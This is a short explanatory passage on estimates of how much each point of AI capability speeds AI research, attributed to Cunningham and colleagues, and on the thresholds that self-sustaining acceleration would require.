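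Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would make research less than twice as productive, but sustained acceleration requires it to become three times as productive. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may not reflect how much faster research as a whole has become. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

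The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which present feedback already exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold. If it grows ninefold a year while efficiency triples, the threshold rises, and each point of capability has to make research about 31% more productive.
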